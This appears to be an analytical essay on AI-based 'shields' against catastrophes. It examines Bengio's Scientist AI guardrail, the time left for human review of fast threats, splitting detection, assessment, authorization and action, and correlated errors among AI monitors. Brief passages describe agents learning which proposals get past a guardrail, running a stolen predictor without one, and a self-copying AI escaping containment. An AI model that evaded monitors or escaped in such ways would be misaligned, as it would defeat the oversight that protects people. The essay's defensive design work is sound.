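The argument about coordinated mistakes fits a chatbot better than a shield. Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large. A shield may make its most important decision only once, such as whether to isolate a country's hospitals. An ordinary error in that decision could be disastrous without any coordination.

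Small risks can also add up, as they did in the game. Suppose ten responses each add 0.9 to the log-odds of harm, just under the threshold of 1, and their effects add together. Together they add 9, which would raise a risk of 1 in a million to about 0.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check that the guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use. One option they mention is an overall risk budget that individual decisions draw on.

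The 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own but proposes several. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also paraphrase or translate the question to check whether the predictor still distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X".

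### Objections and replies

A model's answers might not match what it has learned internally. AI researchers call the problem of making them match "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, the network might have picked up signs that a containment plan would fail, but its stated probability might not reflect them. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor must reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, which people could inspect, and that training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. They concede that this is a partial solution, because some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words. They argue that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it produces a coordinated pattern of errors, so their argument again depends on the two unmeasured factors.

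Predictions can also change what they predict. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. For example, if a shield announces a 70 percent chance that malware will reach a second country, network operators there may respond by disconnecting, which would make the 70 percent estimate too high.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. This removes the AI's incentive to manipulate, but a shield needs predictions of what will happen after it issues a warning. The 2026 version therefore treats releasing a prediction as an action with its own effects. The scaffold looks for a probability that remains correct after its release. If the chance of spread is 70 percent without a warning, and announcing a probability of q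 reduces it by 0.4q, the scaffold solves q = 0.7 − 0.4q and announces 50 percent.

Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. For example, a forecast of panic may cause panic when a forecast of calm would have kept people calm. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold select between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lower predicted harm. This keeps the choice out of the predictor's training, but the shield is then selecting which future to bring about, so somebody has to take responsibility for the criteria.

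The theorem measures danger relative to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard. There are many records of ordinary computer failures but hardly any of engineered pandemics. Bengio and colleagues answer that a well-trained predictor should express its uncertainty, and that operators should leave conservative margins and prefer abstention when uncertainty is large. This reply is reasonable for a research assistant but much weaker for a shield, because uncertainty will be large when an attack is new, and abstaining then may be the worst choice.

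Finally, the predictor may arrive too late. Bengio said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. LawZero would first have to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. The 2026 design can't start from an existing language model, although its authors think that experiments with one could provide useful evidence. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio replies that he is increasingly confident of success within a reasonable time, but acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents.

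There are better reasons for hope than his confidence. Developers could add a guardrail to agents that already exist, so the plan doesn't require everyone to stop building them. An early version might also be useful in a shield for easier questions, such as how many patients depend on a network. Estimating that takes far less intelligence than finding a hidden purpose in a superhuman agent's plan.

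### What the safety case leaves out

Bengio and colleagues set out to show that the predictor will not develop harmful goals of its own. They exclude several other dangers:

- misuse by people who deploy an honest predictor for harmful ends
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation
- adversarial queries, which attackers design to produce wrong answers
- the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the predictor
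- deployments in which several predictors interact

A shield would face all of these. Honest probabilities are as useful to an attacker as to a defender, since an attacker could ask which of several plans is most likely to succeed. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such an answer, but it is separate from the predictor, so a thief who copied the predictor could run it without the guardrail. According to Infobae, Bengio agrees that a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and needs strong governance.

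Adversarial queries are a particular concern because every shield has opponents. An attacker could plant false reports or shape an attack so that it looks harmless. Even an agent on the defenders' side could learn which proposals get past the guardrail. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed adversarial queries as an open problem, along with avoiding excessive caution and translating ordinary-language descriptions of harm into something the system can assign a probability to. Separating claims from facts helps against planted reports, but not if the attacker can corrupt the measurements that the dataset treats as facts.

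The last two exclusions cover most of what would turn a predictor into a shield. A scaffold has to propose and trigger the responses, and a large shield would probably use several predictors. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether the safety argument still holds when the predictors interact.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agentic systems built on the predictor as outside the paper's scope. It adds that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions. It also quotes LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI systems. The paper doesn't support a claim that strong, because monitoring depends on avoiding honest mistakes and resisting attempts to fool the guardrail, neither of which the paper covers.

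### What a guardrail cannot stop

A guardrail can stop only the actions that someone submits to it. The one that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 was meant for agents designed to submit their actions to it. In the hospital example, a guardrail can block the containment plan that the shield's own services submit for approval, but it can't block the malware, because the criminals don't submit it.

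Guardrails could still prevent some attacks before they start. If AI companies put them around all their models, a criminal who asked one of those models to write malware would get a refusal. But criminals could run a stolen or publicly downloadable model without a guardrail, and some attacks need no AI. Blocking proposals also doesn't slow an attack that has already begun outside the system.

In a shield, the predictor can assess threats, for instance by estimating how quickly malware will spread and which hospitals it will reach. It can also vet the shield's responses, so that containing the malware doesn't shut down ventilators. Other components and people have to gather the evidence and devise, approve and carry out the responses before the attack does its damage.

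## How much time each kind of threat leaves for human decision

A shield has to finish responding before the damage becomes irreversible, which gives it a time budget:

detection + assessment + authorization + action < time until the damage is irreversible

The left side adds up how long each function takes. In *Internet Quarantine*, a study of how to contain self-spreading programs, Moore, Shannon and colleagues defined reaction time similarly, as the time a defence needs to detect an attack, inform every participating computer and activate the countermeasure. Their definition doesn't include time for authorization, and their simulations suggested that a successful defence would have to react automatically within minutes. Other threats leave enough time for a person to decide.

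### What a review costs

Many threats grow by doubling, at least at first. If a threat doubles every d, a review lasting h multiplies it by

2^(h/d)

The Slammer worm shows how little time a threat can leave for human decision. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help, and Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm had filled much of the available bandwidth, but within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 machines. A duty officer who needed five minutes to approve a filter would have acted after the fastest growth was over.

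Many sites installed a filter within an hour, which is fast for a human response. The filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the worm's spread, because it had already infected almost every vulnerable computer.

Epidemics are much slower. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) that cases in Europe initially doubled about every three days. At that rate, a one-day review lets cases grow by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. That is a large increase, but a government might reasonably accept it to avoid closing a country by mistake.

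If defenders will accept at most 10 percent growth in a threat during a review, the review can last about 0.14 × d, where d is the threat's doubling time. The table includes Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled in about 37 minutes.

| Threat | Doubling time | Growth during a five-minute review | Longest review with at most 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | The worm runs out of room | About 1 second |
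| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 percent | About 5 minutes |
| Covid-19 in Europe, early 2020 | 3 days | Less than 0.1 percent | About 10 hours |

In an epidemic, human review is rarely the longest delay. Pellis and colleagues found that where health services detect cases mainly in hospital, they usually take at least nine days to detect an infection. If infections double every three days, there may be eight times as many by then. The same lag hides the effect of countermeasures. After Britain first advised people with symptoms to isolate themselves, daily confirmed cases kept rising for nine days, to roughly eight times their earlier level.

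By the formula, responding a week earlier would make the epidemic about 80% smaller at any given date, while removing a one-day review would make it only about 20% smaller. An AI service that finds the first cluster of cases sooner would therefore help much more than one that approves the response without human review.

### Attacks on computers

Detection and containment of a fast worm have to be automatic, but they don't require much understanding of the worm. Moore and colleagues point out in their quarantine study that recognizing a worm well enough to block it is far easier than understanding the flaw it exploits.

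The type of filter also affects how long defenders have. One type blocks traffic from infected computers, so it needs an update for every new victim. Another blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so one update covers every copy. CAIDA's *Reaction times*, slides from an Internet research group, compares the two for a worm that sends ten probes a second. To limit the worm to 10 percent of vulnerable computers after a day, defenders must start blocking infected computers within 25 minutes, or blocking the code within three hours. Three hours would be enough for an engineer to check the filter. But ten probes a second is slow compared with Slammer, which averaged about 4,000 a second per infected computer.

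Repair takes longer because engineers usually need days to write and test a security update, and owners need longer to install it. In the Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days for most affected computers to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later.

Slammer was also easy to filter because few critical services needed the port it used (a port is a numbered channel for one kind of traffic). Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Because the attacker chooses the port, the same automatic response could be harmless in one attack and disastrous in another.

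Some attacks may be too fast even for machines to respond to. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 paper that simulated a worm carrying a list of targets compiled in advance. In the simulation, the worm reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds. No defence that has to notice the attack and then warn computers around the world is likely to work in time, and only preparation would help. A guardian agent would face the same limit, so its speed would give it little advantage here over a shield of bounded services.

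Human intruders, with or without AI, usually work through one network at a time, so defenders face a deadline rather than a threat that keeps doubling. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike calls a 65 percent increase in speed from 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one case, intruders began extracting data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

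These figures come from a company that sells defences, and they cover all criminal intrusions, so they don't show how fast a fully AI-run attack would be. They do suggest that a person who sees an alert promptly has time to assess the average intrusion but not the fastest. So it makes sense for a script to cut off a single suspicious computer at once and for a person to decide whether to disconnect the whole hospital.

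The time that self-copying AI systems would leave is harder to estimate, because their speed would depend on how quickly they could obtain suitable computers. The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte message. If a large model took up a terabyte, sending one copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, and the copy would need powerful hardware at the other end. Such a system would probably spread more slowly than a worm, but the damage might become irreversible as soon as one copy was running where nobody could find it. Blocking the transfer and cancelling the system's passwords must therefore happen at machine speed. Investigators can take longer to work out how it escaped and whether other systems have the same fault.

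### Missiles, solar storms and asteroids

A missile attack leaves minutes between launch and impact, so detection, tracking and interception have to run at machine speed. People can authorize interception in advance, as in Drexler's space-based shield. A protective shield has no reason to automate retaliation, because retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight, and an automated system could launch in response to a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983.

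Severe solar storms give more warning. The Sun throws out a cloud of charged particles and magnetic field that can damage power grids, and the cloud usually takes a day or more to reach Earth. Forecasters can see the eruption early, but the harm it will do depends largely on the direction of the cloud's magnetic field, which they can measure reliably only when the cloud passes spacecraft near Earth, less than an hour before it arrives. Grid operators can spend the first day deciding what to do at each level of severity, so that only the last measurement and the switching have to be quick.

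Asteroids usually leave the most time, provided that astronomers find them. A large object on a collision course may be years or decades away, so human institutions can deliberate over every stage after detection. Speed in the rest of the system doesn't help if nobody has found the asteroid. Computers are most useful for searching telescope images and calculating orbits.

### Engineered pathogens

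The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Even if it succeeds, an epidemic that doubles every three days would double 33 times in those 100 days, enough to turn one infection into more than the world's population. Vaccines can arrive in time only if isolation, distancing and other measures slow the spread first. If those measures stretched the doubling time to 30 days, the epidemic would grow about tenfold in 100 days.

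An engineered pathogen could leave less time than a natural one. An attacker who infected 1,000 people in different cities on the same day would skip about ten doublings in the number of infections, which would remove about a month of warning at the early Covid-19 rate.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that the mission's 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen, most steeply for treatments, and the systems for activating a rapid response remained under-tested. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

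A real test came on 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026) reported the first human trial of a vaccine designed for the virus on 14 July, day 60. The developers had a head start because they used the same technology as the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. Even so, the first vaccination in a trial of whether it prevents the disease took place on 30 November, day 199, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Initial results were not due until January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*.

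Better AI could shorten some of this, particularly the design of vaccines. But it can't make people develop immunity sooner, and a trial has to wait until enough unprotected people fall ill for researchers to see a difference between them and the vaccinated. Faster approval would not have found the missing patients either. More than six months into the outbreak, new cases were still appearing among people nobody was monitoring as contacts, according to the Associated Press's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026).

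Speed still matters a great deal for threats that unfold over months. Africanews' *Fairer vaccine sharing could save millions in next pandemic, study finds* (2026) describes a model of an influenza pandemic in which faster vaccine development cut deaths from 58.5 million to 23.9 million. Distributing the vaccines by need instead of ability to pay saved more than 2.7 million further lives, and greater public confidence in vaccines saved another 1.9 million. The last two gains depend on political decisions and trust, which machine speed does little to improve.

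A shield against pathogens could run AI services continuously to look for unusual illnesses or genetic sequences and to propose vaccine designs. People would have hours to check an alarm and perhaps a day to decide on quarantine, though each day of delay would cause a known amount of harm.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expected people to hand over tactical decisions to AI systems, such as how to steer a missile or when to launch an interceptor, because whoever decides faster has the advantage. He thought they had little reason to hand over strategy. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria but are usually less urgent, so quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options and leave the choice to people.

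People can take a long time to choose a strategy that includes very fast responses. Drexler's example was American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate, overwhelming counterstrike. Grid operators do the same on a smaller scale when they decide in advance what to disconnect in a solar storm.

A fast threat that nobody foresaw is the difficult case. Drexler expected that few events would demand "superhumanly-swift" strategic rethinking, especially if leaders had already made good use of AI advice. When one did, a leader could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice. Leaders could also approve strategies that allowed great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

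If a worm as fast as Slammer spread through ordinary web traffic and no existing filter could tell it from legitimate use, blocking that traffic would cut hospitals off from their records and pharmacies from their suppliers. The decision would have strategic stakes but would have to be made in tactical time. Even a gut decision made in one minute would let the worm double seven times, multiplying it more than a hundredfold. Letting the system choose its own response would solve the speed problem, but a system that may choose any response to any emergency is close to a guardian agent that acts only in emergencies.

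The rarity of a threat is also less reassuring for a shield than for Drexler's original argument. He asked whether competition would push leaders to routinely give up strategic control, and an occasional surprise would not do that. But a shield against global catastrophe may fail permanently the first time it faces a threat it can't handle, and a threat with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a century.

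Drexler's position is stronger if planners have to anticipate only what an attack does, not how it works. Researchers had predicted fast worms before Slammer appeared. With a playbook, a set of responses approved in advance for stated conditions, networks could have slowed any unfamiliar traffic that doubled within a minute, whichever flaw the worm used. For the imaginary web worm, networks might slow traffic for an hour instead of blocking it, while people worked out what to do.

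This approach needs a mild, reversible response that holds the threat back, and no such response can hold back a missile while people decide what to do. An attacker might also trigger the playbook on purpose to slow the web. Drexler is probably right about most threats, but a few are fast, unforeseen and impossible to hold back with a reversible measure. For those, people can accept the risk, give a machine wide discretion, or make the world less vulnerable beforehand.

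### Buying time in advance

Hardening means removing weaknesses before an attack. In the model from the quarantine study by Moore and colleagues, the early growth rate of a worm that picks its targets at random is proportional to the number of vulnerable computers. If owners protect half of them, the number of infected computers initially takes twice as long to double.

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that Slammer used about six months before the worm appeared. If the owners of nine in ten vulnerable computers had installed it, then under the model Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. During a five-minute review, it would have grown by a factor of about 12 instead of billions. An outbreak that began with one infected computer would have reached about a dozen by the end of the review, few enough that the duty officer could plausibly have authorized the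 response.

Limiting how quickly every computer can contact new ones might similarly slow worms by up to ten times, with little inconvenience to most legitimate users. The worms would still spread exponentially, so the limits would only give defenders more time for another response. Defenders can also install a filter for a known flaw before anyone has written a worm to exploit it. CAIDA's *Fundamental Limits* suggests this could be highly successful. Such a filter could stop even a worm that spreads in half a second, because it doesn't have to wait for an alarm.

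Isolation can protect part of a system when the rest fails. The same slides suggest that Internet providers that take part in containment may be able to save themselves even if the rest of the Internet goes down. Isolation is most useful when the isolated part can keep working. A hospital that can run its ventilators and read its patient records offline loses little when a script disconnects it by mistake. So the script can follow a simple rule, and the hospital doesn't need a highly intelligent system to weigh the consequences in seconds.

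Stockpiles save time at the action stage, because defenders don't have to make the supplies after the attack starts. allAfrica's *Global Initiative Launched to Improve Access to Mpox Vaccines* (2026) describes a permanent stock of mpox vaccine, launched in August 2026, that any country can use in an outbreak. Manufacturers can also build stocks before a trial ends. CEPI says the Serum Institute of India had already made about 620,000 doses of the Bundibugyo vaccine when the efficacy trial began.

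How useful a stockpile is depends on how well its planners predicted the threat. Ervebo, an Ebola vaccine, was already approved when the Bundibugyo outbreak began, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, holds 500,000 doses. According to allAfrica, however, the approval covers a different strain, and nobody knows how well the vaccine works against Bundibugyo. The World Health Organization advised using it against Bundibugyo only in research until there was better evidence.

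## Separating detection, assessment, authorization and action

A shield built from bounded services can assign detection, assessment, authorization and action to different components. A mistake in one component then does no damage unless the others pass it on, and an attacker who takes over one component does not control the whole shield. This works only if no component can do another's job and the components don't all make the same mistake.

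### What goes into and out of each stage

A detector takes in raw signals, such as the traffic on a hospital network, and issues an alert with the evidence attached. It should be unable to change anything in the network it monitors. If it could disconnect computers, anyone who learned how to trigger it could use it to disconnect them. A detector can fail by missing an attack or raising a false alarm, and an attacker may be able to disable it by cutting off its inputs.

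The assessment service takes in alerts and background records and outputs probabilities for what the threat is, how far it will spread, and how much harm each available response would cause or prevent. Scientist AI is one candidate for this role. The service needs no access to the network switches, and it should be unable to delete alerts, because otherwise it could hide an attack completely. Its most worrying failure is a confident wrong answer, which may come from a gap in its training or from evidence that the attacker planted.

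The authorizer receives a proposed response with its assessment and either permits or refuses the response. It may be a duty officer or a simple program that applies a playbook. It should be unable to write proposals or carry out responses, so that nobody can approve and carry out their own plan. Authorization fails when it blocks or delays a needed response or approves a harmful one. Harmful approvals are more likely when an officer receives more alarms than anyone could read.

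The action stage receives a permission, changes something in the world and reports the result. The actuator should be unable to do anything the permission doesn't specify. It may fail to work, act on the wrong target, or leave a ward cut off long after the danger has passed.

### Permissions that an actuator can check

This division applies two long-standing principles of computer security. Least privilege gives each component only the access its task requires, which limits the damage if a component is hijacked. Separation of duties prevents any one person or program from completing a sensitive operation alone, as when one bank employee enters a large payment and another has to release it. An attacker then has to hijack at least two components.

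Neither principle helps much if the actuator carries out every order it receives, so it needs a way to check that the authorizer approved each action. The permission can be a short digital message that names one action, one target, an expiry time and a serial number. The authorizer signs it with a secret key. The actuator holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It acts only if the signature is valid, the target is correct, the permission has not expired and it has not received the serial number before.

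Suppose the message permits one disconnection of ward 7 before 14:05. An attacker who copies it can't use it on ward 8, on the next day, or a second time on ward 7. The orchestrator can deliver the message but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. For drastic actions, the actuator can require signatures from two authorizers whose keys are stored in different places.

Expiry also limits the component that keeps issuing requests to the services, because it can no longer act if an authorizer stops renewing its permissions.

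A thief with the secret key can sign any permission, and an attacker who turns back the actuator's clock can reuse an expired one. Designers also have to decide what happens when a permission expires. If the ward reconnects automatically, the malware may get back in, but if it stays disconnected, a five-minute permission can have effects that last for days. A valid signature also shows only that the authorizer approved the action, not that the attack is real.

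### Earthquake warning as a working example

Earthquake early warning already divides the work in much this way. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington, detects the first waves of an earthquake. These waves rarely do damage and travel faster than the ones that do, so a warning can arrive before the strong shaking.

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earthquake warning system turns sensor data into alerts. About 1,400 seismic stations send data to four centres, where algorithms estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude. Another algorithm estimates how strongly the ground will shake in each area. A decision module then publishes a message if the estimates meet set criteria. No official approves individual alerts, because USGS and the state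 emergency agencies agreed on the minimum thresholds beforehand.

USGS publishes the estimates, and separate organizations decide what to do with them. These partners either alert people or trigger machines, according to USGS's *Technical Engagement Start-Up Guide* (2025). BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, has a server that automatically signals trains to slow down when the expected shaking exceeds level IV on the Mercalli intensity scale. People make the less urgent decision to return trains to normal, and after a large earthquake the control centre waits until staff have inspected the track.

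USGS's *Technical Performance Report Guidelines for License to Operate Conversion* (2025) also set limits for partners, who must demonstrate that their products respect the alert thresholds, stay inside their approved areas and can handle a notice that an alert was false. Partners must also explain how they protect their login credentials for the alert servers. Pilot projects face a stricter condition, according to SDAO's *Access ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, guidance for local service districts in Oregon. They must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, and their automated actions must have no potential to cause injury, damage or loss. Slowing a train can meet that condition, but a shield that disconnected a country's hospitals could not, so it would need more reliable alarms than ShakeAlert does.

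Where stations are dense, ShakeAlert typically publishes its first alert 4 to 6 seconds after an earthquake begins, and many users receive it 0.5 to 5 seconds later. People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so places close to the epicentre may get no useful warning. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, stations were sparse and the first estimate took 15 seconds. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking still ranged from 5 to 55 seconds. This success was partly luck, because a spurious signal from one station kept the estimated location accurate.

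Early estimates of an earthquake's magnitude are often too high, so ShakeAlert limits how far the first alerts can reach. For the first five seconds, an alert can cover only places within 100 kilometres of the earthquake. In a 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later it had fallen to 5.5. McGuire and colleagues say the temporary limit kept emergency alerts from going to Sacramento unnecessarily. A shield could likewise isolate one computer on the first alert but require more evidence before isolating a hospital.

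ShakeAlert's record is good. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system rated 95 events strong enough for public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023, and 94 of them came from real earthquakes. The system failed to produce an estimate for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the edge of its coverage area.

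On 4 December 2025, phones as far away as San Francisco received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. ShakeAlert usually requires signals from at least four stations for a first detection, and it had five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes three of the false readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth to a faulty seismometer and the fifth to local noise in a city. Three independent errors were therefore enough to cause a false alert, although the four-station minimum seems to require four.

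A ShakeAlert scientist told the *New York Times* that software safeguards should have discarded the bad data but did not (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Having several delivery partners didn't help, because they all relied on the same message. The consequences were mild mainly because the system's action was to send an alert. Engineers then temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations to prevent another false alert, which left them with less data from that area.

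### The arithmetic of redundancy

A simple calculation shows how much a shared fault can matter. Suppose three detectors each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of days and each catch 90 percent of attacks, and the shield responds only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, the figures are

false alarms: 0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000 days

attacks caught: 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent

Suppose that 10 percent of each detector's false alarms have a cause that sets off all three, such as a faulty data link. The other false alarms almost never coincide, so all three detectors would give a false alarm together on about 1 day in 1,000, a thousand times as often as before.

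How far people should trust an alarm also depends on how often attacks occur. With one real attack in 10,000 days, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.729) / (0.0001 × 0.729 + false alarms per day)

If the detectors' errors are independent, about 99 percent of alarms would be real. With the shared cause, only about 7 percent would be, even though each detector is no less accurate than before.

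The table compares this rule with two less demanding ones.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks caught | Chance that an alarm is real, independent errors | Chance that an alarm is real, 10 percent of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 90% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Two of three agree | 97% | 25% | 7% |
| All three agree | 73% | 99% | 7% |

Requiring unanimity makes alarms much more trustworthy when errors are independent, though it misses more attacks. If the errors share a cause, unanimous alarms are barely more trustworthy than those raised by two out of three, and the rule still misses about a quarter of attacks. For even half of the unanimous alarms to be real, designers would have to get the shared portion of false alarms below about 0.7 percent.

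These calculations assume that the detectors miss attacks independently, but a clever attacker would look for a method that all of them miss. If any one detector could raise the alarm, three independent detectors would catch 99.9 percent of attacks, while three that miss the same attacks would catch only 90 percent.

ShakeAlert's record of 94 real events out of 95 depends partly on how often earthquakes occur. The system had a real event about every 15 days and one false event in almost four years. If it had watched for something that happens once in 10,000 days, with the same single false event, only about one alarm in eight would have been real. Alarms from a shield against rare catastrophes would therefore be less credible than ShakeAlert's, even at the same false-alarm rate.

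### How far AI models err together

If the detectors or assessors are AI models, buying them from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

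Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture tended to agree more on their errors. They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after allowing for those similarities. A designer who picks the best available model for every stage may therefore end up with models that make the same errors.

Later work has measured what this does to panels of AI judges, models that grade the answers of others. A common way to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth is

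n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would never be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, 51 in all, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

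Panels can still be useful, but they don't always outperform their best member. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often agreed on the same wrong answer and outvoted it.

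These correlations come from exam questions and grading tasks, where errors are far more common than false alarms should be in a shield, so they may not carry over. If they did, the 10 percent in the calculation above would be optimistic. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families. If about a third of the detectors' false alarms had a common cause, the chance that a unanimous alarm was real would fall to about 2 percent.

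People who work separately make similar mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites evidence that inputs designed to fool one model often fool other models with a similar structure. An attacker could therefore develop such inputs on a publicly available model and use them against a shield's private models.

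Designers can look for components that fail for different reasons, such as a program that counts offline ventilators and a language model that reads suspicious code. During a 2019 earthquake, ShakeAlert's seismic data arrived late, but its satellite-positioning stations, whose data travel separately, kept working normally. However, the algorithm that uses the satellite-positioning data can't start until a seismic algorithm has detected an earthquake, so it can't compensate for a missed detection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave together, because counting companies or model families may overstate their diversity. For a shield, that would mean running all the detectors on the same realistic attacks and false alarms and recording which errors coincide.

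### The CrowdStrike outage

Reliance on a few suppliers can turn one flaw into many simultaneous failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this for AI, since a fault in one widely used model can affect every application built on it. A widely used defensive product failed this way on 19 July 2024, without any attacker involved, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, which detects and blocks attacks on customers' computers. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

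CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of inputs available to the rules for recognizing attacks. A definition file specified 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules in the update required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

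CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught this. Its automated tests used rules that accepted anything as the 21st input, so they never triggered the fault. The Content Validator, a nominally independent program that examined the new rules before release, was also built on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed the update.

The sensor also had extensive privileges. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike says kernel access gives security software a broad view of activity and lets it block malicious programs. Least privilege is hard to apply to a defence that needs deep access to work.

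CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group first and reaches others only if nothing goes wrong. This would probably have confined the crashes to a few machines. It also makes everyone else wait for protection, which is a serious drawback when an attack spreads in minutes. A shield's operators might avoid the wait by testing the software thoroughly in quiet periods and changing only its settings in an emergency, but even a change of settings can bring a system down. CrowdStrike's faulty update was itself configuration data and contained no new code.

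### What the split costs

Each handover takes time. McGuire and colleagues estimate that sending data from the stations and alerts to users typically adds about 5 seconds to ShakeAlert's processing time. That delay is modest in most emergencies, but a worm as fast as Slammer would grow by about half in that time.

Information can also get lost between stages. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, one ShakeAlert algorithm made quick estimates from the first 4 to 5 seconds of data at each station. Another, suited to large earthquakes, used the whole record. The component that combined them gave much more weight to the quick estimate, even after longer records were available. McGuire and colleagues say the combined estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if the data links had worked properly. A later version of the system shifts the emphasis between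 algorithms as an earthquake grows.

The authorizer has a related problem, because it sees only what the assessor reports. If the assessor rates a file as almost certainly malware and isolating the ward as safe, a duty officer has little reason to refuse. Designers can weaken the assessor's influence by giving the authorizer the original evidence and a second assessment based on different data. The assessor's report can also include uncertainty estimates, as ShakeAlert messages do for magnitude and location. But these additions give the officer more to read, and during a fast attack the officer may have time to read only one number.

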